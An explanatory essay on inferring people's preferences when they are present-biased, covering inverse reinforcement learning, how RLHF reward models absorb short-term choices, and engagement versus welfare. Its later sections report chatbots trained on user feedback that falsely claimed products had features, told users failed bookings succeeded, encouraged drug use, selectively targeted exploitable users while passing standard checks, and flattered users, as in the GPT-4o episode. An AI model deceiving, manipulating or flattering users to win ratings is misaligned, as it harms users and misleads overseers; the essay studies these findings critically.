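An assistant usually has to infer how a user makes decisions as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever process turns rewards into behavior. Present bias, naivete and random noise are features of the planner.

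"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. This is because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward function is. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. The paper also applies an earlier result to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

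The obvious reply is that such planners are contrived and that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They find that several absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person's only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they do.
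- The person dislikes doing exactly what they do, and always picks what they like least.

A program for any of these explanations needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra instructions. Any other explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing the goal in an explanation also adds little length. If "values fitness but is present-biased" fits someone's behavior, so does "hates fitness and chooses whatever a present-biased fitness lover would choose", which is about as simple.

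The argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, because the sensible ones have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The main objection does not need this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were equally simple, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

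Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals from behavior requires normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply these. The β-δ model combined with the long-run criterion is one example, since it describes the planner with a few numbers and treats a β below 1 as an error to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. An assistant could adopt the same assumptions, but its developers would have to defend them on grounds other than predictive accuracy.

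### Observing people in several environments

If the planner is known, observing a person's behavior in different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that with n states and m actions in each, there are nm unknown rewards, but choice probabilities supply only n(m − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. They prove that observing behavior for the same rewards in a second environment, or at a second discount rate, can determine every reward up to a single constant, provided the two cases differ enough for the combined equations to have only one solution apart from that constant.

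An observer who can choose the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a method in which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

In the gym example, suppose the user also visits a second gym where the immediate payoff is the same but only half of the visits have any later effect. If the effort is 6 and the later benefit is 8, a visit there is worth −6 + 0.7 × 4 = −3.2 on the day. If the visit is instead pleasant but harmful later, it is worth 1 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3. The user would go much more often under the second explanation, so the assistant could tell the two apart. This works because switching gyms changes only the future payoffs, as an exclusion restriction requires.

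But the calculation relied on knowing that β is 0.7. Without that, the assistant can work out the effort from the two gyms, but only the product of β and the benefit, not each separately. A third gym with different odds wouldn't help. To separate them, the assistant would need a different kind of environment, such as one with binding sign-ups the evening before. Cao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming exponential discounting at known rates.

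They also warn that when the environments are too similar, small errors in the measured choices produce large errors in the inferred rewards. If nothing is assumed about the planner, adding environments would not help, because the planner's choices might not depend on the reward function in any of them.

Combining data from several people requires another strong assumption, that they share the same reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes what two or three experts reveal when they act optimally for the same reward function but face different conditions or discount at different rates. Experts who demonstrate one task to a robot might share a reward function, but users of a calendar assistant differ in how much they dislike exercise.

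Some methods allow for small errors in the model of behavior. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a person who acts as if pursuing a slightly different reward function, as long as it is the same one in every environment. Present bias does not fit this description because, without β, no single reward function explains both of the gym-goer's choices. They behave as if the benefit were 8 when signing up the evening before, but as if it were 5.6 on the day.

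### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

Developers could also let a program learn the planner from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the appeal with a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that attributes all such behavior to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

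Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples of behavior, paired with the true rewards, to learn how the person planned. The network then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 examples. A second method was given no true rewards and started by assuming that the person was close to optimal. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

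| Simulated person | Assuming optimal choices | Assuming random noise only | Learning from known rewards | Learning without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% |
| Naive, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% |

Learning from known rewards gave the best result for all four. The advantage was small without noise, possibly because these people usually reached the best square in the end, and identifying that square is enough to do well on this task. Someone who never gets to the gym doesn't reveal their goal in this way.

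However, the network could only approximate how people plan, so it performed worse than an exact planner in some cases. For a simulated person with no bias or noise, a program with an exact planner achieved 98 percent and the network that learned from known rewards achieved 87 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are less discouraging. The exact planner also did better for naive people without noise (96 percent against 91), even though it ignored their bias, but with noise it achieved only 48 percent. Averaged across all twelve kinds of simulated people, it achieved 72 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues also expected the loss to shrink as neural networks became better at planning.

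In the same experiment, another network was trained without any assumption about the planner, learning the planner and the rewards together from scratch. Acting on the goals it inferred earned only about 3 percent of the maximum reward. Yet it correctly predicted 71 percent of a naive person's actions on new grids with the same rewards, compared with 59 percent for the network that had learned from known rewards. Anyone who chose the network that better predicted behavior would therefore have chosen the one with nearly useless goals, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

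With real people, the hard part is finding tasks with known rewards. A researcher can decide how many points a game awards, but not how tiring or boring it is to play, and present bias concerns such immediate feelings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) faces the same difficulty because it also learns the link between behavior and rewards from training data instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues also assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks, which is risky for present bias because experiments find much more of it in choices about effort than in choices about money.

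A person's way of choosing may also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best but cannot reliably learn how much better it is than the others. If the person's choices settle into a softmax rule based on their true rewards, the observer can learn both. The model does not include time inconsistency, and neither assumption suits a naive person who makes and breaks the same plan every week, because that person's average loss need not shrink.

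### When a known bias makes behavior more informative

A bias can also reveal more about preferences than perfectly rational behavior would. If Alice had no present bias and did not mind walking, going straight to the cafe would show only that she valued it at more than 10, the value of a donut. If the observer knows that she is naive with k = 1, her actual detour shows that the value is between 15 and 20.

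Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations of several biases. In one simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching the three-step driver removed about half of the uncertainty about which of four goals the driver had, while watching the seven-step driver removed almost none.

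This benefit requires a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the program's inferences about their goals could be less accurate than its guess before seeing any behavior. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed only noise.

None of these simulations directly tests naive or sophisticated people. The study includes a form of hyperbolic discounting, but in that version a person's present and future selves value the future in the same way, so their choices don't conflict with their plans.

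The gym example suggests that an approximate β can help in the same way. An observer who sees the cut-off of 5.6 and assumes β = 0.8 estimates the benefit at 7. If β is actually 0.7, that estimate is closer to the true benefit of 8 than the 5.6 inferred by an observer who ignores the bias. But if the user has no present bias, the benefit is 5.6, and an assistant that assumed β = 0.8 would wrongly push them to go on days when the effort was 6.

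## What a reward model learns from present-biased choices

Chatbot developers infer people's goals by showing them two answers to the same request and recording which one they pick. They fit a reward model to these picks and use it to train the chatbot. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually doesn't account for when the benefits of an answer arrive.

### How delayed benefits shrink

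A standard reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(r(A) - r(B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the softmax rule for two options, so the log-odds of preferring A are r(A) − r(B).

Suppose an answer gives the user a payoff g immediately and a payoff b one period later, both measured in units of the noise in the user's choices. A present-biased user who chooses on the spot values the answer at g + βδb. With enough comparisons, the fitted score therefore approaches

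$$r = g + \beta\delta b$$

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request and so does not affect the ranking. The reward model predicts the user's choices correctly, but with δ = 1 and β = 0.7 it leaves out 30 percent of every delayed benefit.

For example, a student asks a chatbot for help with a homework problem. If the chatbot solves it, the student gets 5 units of relief now and nothing later (g = 5, b = 0). If the chatbot teaches the student how to solve it, the student gets 1 unit now and 5 later (g = 1, b = 5). In the long run, teaching is better by 6 to 5. In the moment, teaching is worth only 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 5 from having the chatbot solve it. The log-odds of choosing teaching are −0.5, so the student picks it 38 percent of the time. Without present bias, the student would pick it 73 percent of the time.

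Training then exaggerates the difference. Developers usually train the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. With the standard penalty, a score difference of d multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by e^(d/τ), where τ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gave each kind of answer half the time, and τ is 0.1. A difference of 0.5 then produces odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of doing the homework. The student wanted teaching 38 percent of the time, even in the moment, but the trained chatbot would offer it less than 1 percent of the time.

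As with gym visits, present bias reverses the ranking only when the difference in immediate payoff falls within a certain range. Teaching brings 5 units of later benefit, and its immediate payoff is 4 units lower than that of doing the homework. The reward model ranks teaching wrongly because that difference is between 3.5 and 5 units.

As with the gym-goer's cut-off, accurate predictions would not reveal the error. A student with no present bias who expects a later benefit of 3.5 units also values teaching at 4.5 and makes the same choices, but for that student, doing the homework really is better.

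### Adding choices made the day before

Suppose the student also chooses a day in advance which kind of help they will get. Both payoffs are then in the future, so β multiplies both, and the log-odds of choosing teaching are 0.7 × (6 − 5) = 0.7. The student therefore picks teaching 67 percent of the time.

Let G be the immediate payoff of teaching minus that of doing the homework, and B the same difference in later payoffs. The analyst has two equations:

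$$G + \beta B = -0.5, \qquad \beta\,(G + B) = 0.7$$

There are three unknowns, so many combinations still fit. The table shows some of them.

| β | Immediate difference, G | Later difference, B | Long-run advantage of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | −4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | −12.0 | 12.8 | 0.8 |

The advance choices nevertheless rule out β = 1, which would make the two log-odds equal. They also show that teaching is better in the long run, since its long-run advantage is 0.7/β, which is positive for any β. Developers who only need to know which answer is better in the long run could therefore train on the advance choices alone. Measuring how much better it is would require knowing β.

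Measuring the immediate difference separately supplies the missing equation. The developers could offer the same two kinds of help with a problem that the student will never need to solve again, so that neither answer has any later benefit. If the student then chooses teaching with log-odds of −4 (about 2 percent of the time), G is −4. The first equation gives βB = 3.5 and the second gives β = 0.7, so B is 5. Asking the student to rate the effort on a ten-point scale would not work, because nobody knows how many units of choice noise one point represents.

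The calculation also requires choices to be equally noisy on both dates. If the student answers the advance question carelessly and its log-odds fall to 0.35, the calculation gives a β of 0.79 and a later benefit of 4.4. If they answer it more consistently than they choose in the moment and its log-odds double to 1.4, the estimated β is 0.53 and the benefit is 6.7. News that arrives overnight can also distort the estimate, as in other revision designs.

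### Which training signals are most exposed

RLHF began with paid raters, but companies can also train on what users do. Unlike the raters, users immediately feel some of the consequences of their choices.

| Signal | What the person gets at once | Exposure to present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' judgments of answers for others | Nothing that depends on the answer | Low |
| Users' picks between two answers | The answer they pick | High |
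| Users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Nothing new, but the feeling is fresh | Uncertain |
| Session length | Another reply for each message | High |
| Return visits | Depends on why they return | Mixed |
| Logs of delegated actions | Depends on when they gave the instruction | Low in advance, high on the spot |

A paid rater neither enjoys the student's relief nor benefits from what the student learns, so the rater's own β has little effect on the comparison. Some raters may try to guess what the student would pick, but their guesses might not reflect all of the student's present bias. Fedyk's participants predicted other people's choices as if those people had a β of 0.87. A rater who assumed the same β for the student would value teaching at 5.35 and rank it first.

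Raters' feedback can still be short-sighted, in that they give it before the consequences appear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-shot judgments can mislead when an answer's effects arrive later or depend on what the user does with it. *Position* (2026) adds that labels from a single session give too much weight to soothing the user and keeping the conversation smooth. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they could apply even if no one were present-biased. A perfectly patient rater may prefer the worse answer because they don't know how things will turn out. Present bias can lead a user to pick that answer even when they know exactly what will happen.

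*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists hyperbolic discounting among the biases in human feedback. It proposes estimating how rational a rater is likely to be in each comparison and giving less weight to those where bias is likely. This can help if other, less biased comparisons cover the same kind of answer. But if every student chooses in the moment, giving all their choices less weight makes the reward model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first.

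Users' ratings may reflect what they really want more closely than their picks do. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models a person who values an item for its enrichment u, which is what they really want from it, but also feels a temptation v to choose it. A pick depends on λ_C u + (1 − λ_C)v, and a rating on λ_F u + (1 − λ_F)v. The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

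Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in picks (λ_C) and 0.8 in ratings (λ_F), with the remaining weight on temptation. Teaching has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while doing the homework has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9. Doing the homework then scores higher in picks, 6.6 to 4.4, but teaching scores higher in ratings, 6.8 to 4.2. An analyst who doesn't know the two weights cannot recover the 8 and the 3. However, assuming that λ_F is greater than λ_C is enough to show that teaching is more enriching, because a less enriching option could not score lower in picks and higher in ratings.

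Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on simulated users and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where it outperformed methods that ignored temptation. But they acknowledge that enrichment and temptation are unobservable, so the film data cannot directly confirm the assumption about reflection. That assumption is also more plausible for films than for chatbots, because people usually rate a film after they have seen it but may rate a chatbot's answer while they are still enjoying the relief, before any later benefit arrives.

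Logs of delegated actions could be the most informative of these signals if developers keep the timestamps. A user who asks an assistant on Sunday to book Tuesday's exercise class is choosing in advance, but if they cancel it on Tuesday afternoon, they are choosing in the moment. A reward model that treats the booking and the cancellation as equally good examples of what the user wants ignores the difference in timing, which would help separate present bias from the user's other preferences.

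### When more engagement means less welfare

Session length is a further problem because people may stay for reasons that have little to do with how much they value the content. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyze a platform that aims to make users happy but observes only how long they stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two sets of preferences, which they call system 1 and system 2. System 1 reacts to each item, such as a post or a video. With probability p, the item appeals to it and the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could be doing elsewhere.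 The paper calls p the content's moreishness and q its span.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p), which cost W each and bring no value. If the user visits at all, the expected session length T and utility S are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The table applies these formulas with W = 1.

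| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Slower to satisfy and less valuable | 0 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Three of these changes lengthen the session from five items to nine, but only one makes the user better off. A platform that measures only session length would rate all three equally successful.

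Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over nine messages could have the same effect, even on a user with perfect self-control. Long sessions with little benefit therefore don't prove that a user has a self-control problem.

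Some moreishness can be good for the user, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable. If v equals 3 + p and q stays at 0.8, utility peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.94, when a session lasts almost 20 items and the user gains nothing from it. Above that, the user stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

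This sudden exit requires a sophisticated user, who quits because system 2 correctly predicts how long system 1 will keep them there. A naive user who expected to leave on time would keep visiting and be worse off, so the platform would not get even this late warning. Return visits are therefore a better sign of welfare than session length only for users who foresee their own behavior, and habit can also bring people back.

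Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which maximizing engagement is nearly harmless. If p never exceeds a small number a, and v always stays within a small distance e of some value v₀, the user loses at most

$$2eT^{*} + \frac{a(v_0 + e)}{1-a}$$

where T* is the session length with the best content. With a = 0.05, e = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T* = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. But a platform cannot check these conditions using session lengths alone.

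A platform could survey people about how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they do stay. If they want 5 items and consume 9, p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8. Like the student's advance choice, the survey answer adds an equation that in-session behavior cannot provide. The platform could also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction falls with length if p is larger than q and rises if q is larger.

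Developers should not aim only to minimize unwanted time, because it is also zero when people never visit. The right remedy also depends on the content. Suppose developers replace a fifth of the items in the extremely moreish feed with reminders to take a break, which have no value, no moreishness and a span of 0.95. Mixing content averages its parameters, so sessions shrink from 14 items to about 8.5 and utility rises from 1 to 5.7. In a feed with a moreishness of 0.1, the same reminders would lower utility from 9.9 to about 8.1.

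The model is purely theoretical, and p is not an estimate of β. System 1 gives later consequences no weight, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open whether this reflects present bias, mindlessness or something else.

### Hindsight feedback

In *RLHS*, the clearest experiment on the timing of feedback, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The model could see which products had the feature, but the shopper could not. Shoppers got a utility of −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a product with it, depending on whether that product was the cheapest.

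When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the alternative method, hindsight simulation, another language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator saw this outcome before giving feedback. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make it look better by exaggerating, so exaggeration no longer improves its ratings.

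Language models served as the evaluators during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide serious harm, since people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. It is not evidence of present bias, because a perfectly patient shopper who believed the false claim about 8K resolution would have bought the same television. The chatbot inflated the shopper's estimate of b, and β had no role. *RLHS* itself defines utility with exponential discounting.

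Hindsight could also reduce the effect of present bias, because someone who judges an answer later no longer feels the immediate relief. But it could overcorrect. Suppose being taught is so unpleasant that its immediate payoff is −2 instead of 1. Doing the homework then has the higher total payoff, 5 compared with 3. A student who judges both answers just after passing the exam may remember the benefit of being taught but not the unpleasantness. An evaluator who sees the whole sequence of payoffs, as in a simulation, is less likely to make this mistake.

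### Training on users' thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and encouraged drug use when users were tempted.

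The researchers list "myopia" as one of four reasons why people might reward harmful answers, along with a liking for agreement, limited knowledge and malice. The false bookings illustrate limited knowledge, because users could not see that the booking had failed. The conversations about drugs come closest to present bias, because the user gets encouragement now and suffers later. But the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward such encouragement, so the experiment shows how training on this kind of feedback affects a model but doesn't measure how often real people give it.

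In one version, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues point out that this targeting is harder with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

The homework example suggests how personalization could do the same with present bias. Suppose 98 percent of students have β = 1 and 2 percent have β = 0.5. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups will rank teaching first. If the model is also given each student's history, it can learn that the second group values teaching at 3.5 and doing the homework at 5, and the chatbot will do the homework for the students this harms most.

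Standard checks did not reliably reveal the problem. When 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests of flattery and toxicity. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some cases, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking.

### Flattery in deployed chatbots

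OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

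OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but small-scale tests suggested users liked it, and the company released it.

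This episode shows that users' immediate approval can support the release of a model that its developers soon regret. It does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI says only that they likely played a role. It also does not show present bias, since users may have enjoyed the flattery without having wanted a different kind of response beforehand.

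Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. In two experiments, they randomly assigned 1,604 people to receive flattering or more critical advice about a conflict with another person. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. But flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28 percent in a hypothetical conflict and 10 percent in one from their own lives.

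A reward model trained on these ratings would favor flattery. But the participants also became more convinced that they were right, so many might have given the same rating a week later. The experiments did not test for present bias, which would mean that participants knew the criticism would serve them better and chose flattery anyway.

Later regret would be closer to such a sign. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might lead users to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. The paper also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful,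 honest and harmless answers, which sometimes scored the more harmful answer higher.

In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then said they regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." Present bias could produce this kind of regret. But many of the messages led to rejection or a worse argument, so the users may have regretted the result without having broken an earlier plan. In about 50 other cases, users acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had supported, and most expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot, which would not be present bias.

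None of these studies includes advance choices, so none identifies present bias. A company could ask some students on Sunday what kind of help they want on Tuesday, carry out some of these requests, and let other students choose only on Tuesday. Standing instructions offer weaker evidence of the same kind. ChatGPT users can already write in their settings that they want to be taught, and OpenAI could record how often they then ask for the finished answer.

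### What response times add

A reward model is usually trained on which answer a person picked but not on how long they took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that the time can reveal how strong a preference is. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold a in favor of one option. The average rate of accumulation, or drift, is v, the difference in utility between the two options. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2av), which is the Bradley-Terry model again. Stronger preferences also lead to faster choices.

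Response times solve a problem that arises when people's preferences differ. Suppose 80 percent of students value having their homework done 0.5 units more than being taught, and 20 percent value being taught 3 units more. On average, students prefer being taught by 0.2 units. But with a = 0.5 they choose it only 49 percent of the time, so a single reward model ranks doing the homework slightly higher. In the drift-diffusion model, the students with the stronger preference take about 38 percent less time to decide on average. Echenique and colleagues use such differences in response time to recover the average preference, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice.

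On real choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did about as well as a version that knew the threshold beforehand. It did not separate present bias from preference, even though these choices were about when to receive a reward. The drift, which is the difference in utility at the moment of choice, is −0.5 both for the present-biased student who gets 5 units of later benefit from teaching and for the unbiased student who gets 3.5. The two students make the same choices at the same speed, so no number of response times can distinguish them.

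Response times could still help an analyst who also has advance choices. If the student is less careful when choosing in advance, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, faster responses would reveal this and the analyst could correct the estimate of β. This would not work if the evidence were noisier in advance, because the drift-diffusion model measures utility in units of that noise.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for a different purpose, to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few examples. They prove that a simplified, single-layer version of their network cannot always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited data, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. But under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices from one person would recover that person's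 rewards without response times. The result therefore concerns what this kind of network can compute and is weak evidence about what can be learned from choices.

Real response times are also hard to interpret because, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes, they depend on how fast a person works and how complex the task is. The paper's method therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same rater, and uses only their order. In simulations, it matched the performance of a standard reward model with 61 to 83 percent as much data. In the homework example, even comparing one student's response times could mislead, because a long explanation takes longer to read than a finished answer.

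Temptation also makes the speed of a choice ambiguous. In the drift-diffusion model, a student who instantly picks the finished homework has a strong preference for it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a fast reaction comes from system 1, whose preferences do not count toward the user's welfare. If their model is more accurate, a reward model that gives more weight to fast choices will follow the student's impulses even more closely than one that ignores response times.

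## How an assistant should act on an uncertain estimate

Saying the student made a mistake by choosing the finished homework assumes that their plan to learn deserves more weight than their wish for relief. An estimate of β can't justify that assumption, because β only measures how far the student's plan and impulse differ. The assistant still needs a view on which to serve.

### Whose preference counts

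The plan is better under the long-run criterion, which evaluates outcomes with β set to 1. One argument for this criterion should appeal even to someone who is being tempted. The gym-goer with β = 0.7 faces 6 units of effort for 8 units of later benefit. On the day, today's visit is worth −0.4 to them, but a visit tomorrow is worth 1.4. If they had to pick one rule for both days, going twice would be worth −0.4 + 1.4 = 1, and skipping twice would be worth 0. So even now they prefer a rule of going to a rule of skipping, though they want an exception for today and will want another tomorrow.

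This argument barely applies to choices that don't recur, such as whether to leave a wedding early. It also doesn't prove that the exception is an error. People feel the effort when they act, and may underestimate it when they plan. In that case, part of what looks like present bias is a correction to a bad plan.

Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), try to avoid taking sides between a person's conflicting choices. Under their rule, option x is better for someone than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances, including when the choice is made. For the gym-goer, going is better when the effort is below 5.6, because they choose it both the evening before and on the day. Staying at home is better when the effort is above 8. Between 5.6 and 8 their choices conflict, so the rule doesn't rank the two options.

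The rule is attractive because nobody has to estimate β or decide what the user really wants; both cut-offs can be inferred from the user's choices. But it gives no answer on exactly the days when present bias makes the user abandon a plan. More data can't fix this and may make it worse, because a new circumstance can add conflicts but never remove one. If the user's β fell to 0.5 during one bad week, the range without an answer would stretch from 4 to 8.

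Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices people made while misunderstanding their options. This would cover a shopper who bought a television because a chatbot lied about its resolution. But the gym-goer understands both the effort and the benefit, so discarding their choice on the day would require the same judgment that is explicit in the long-run criterion.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the whole attempt to recover people's true preferences from their behavior. They argue that behavioral economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and try to recover what the inner agent wants, but that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. They imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect attention, information and self-control. This customer might still want cake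 when it is at the front of the display and fruit when it is not, without making any mistake in reasoning. There would then be no stable preference to recover.

The objection is a serious problem for any assistant that claims to have discovered its user's true preferences in a log. It matters less when users have said which of their conflicting preferences they want to follow. A smoker who regrets each cigarette may ask for help quitting, and an assistant can act on that request without any theory of an inner agent. The request then justifies the help, rather than an estimate of β. But the smoker can also withdraw the request during a craving, so the assistant still has to decide how much weight to give the withdrawal.

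### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider users' long-term interests, and both warn against overruling users to serve those interests. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

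*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage from the spec that comes closest to addressing present bias. In it, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer. OpenAI's examples are a user who might regret sending an angry email and one who might recognize that the harder choice serves their deeper commitments. The model can raise such considerations, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

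Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. A user who books the same class every Sunday and cancels it every Tuesday would be a better test than an angry email, because the user has already made both decisions and the model doesn't have to predict them.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

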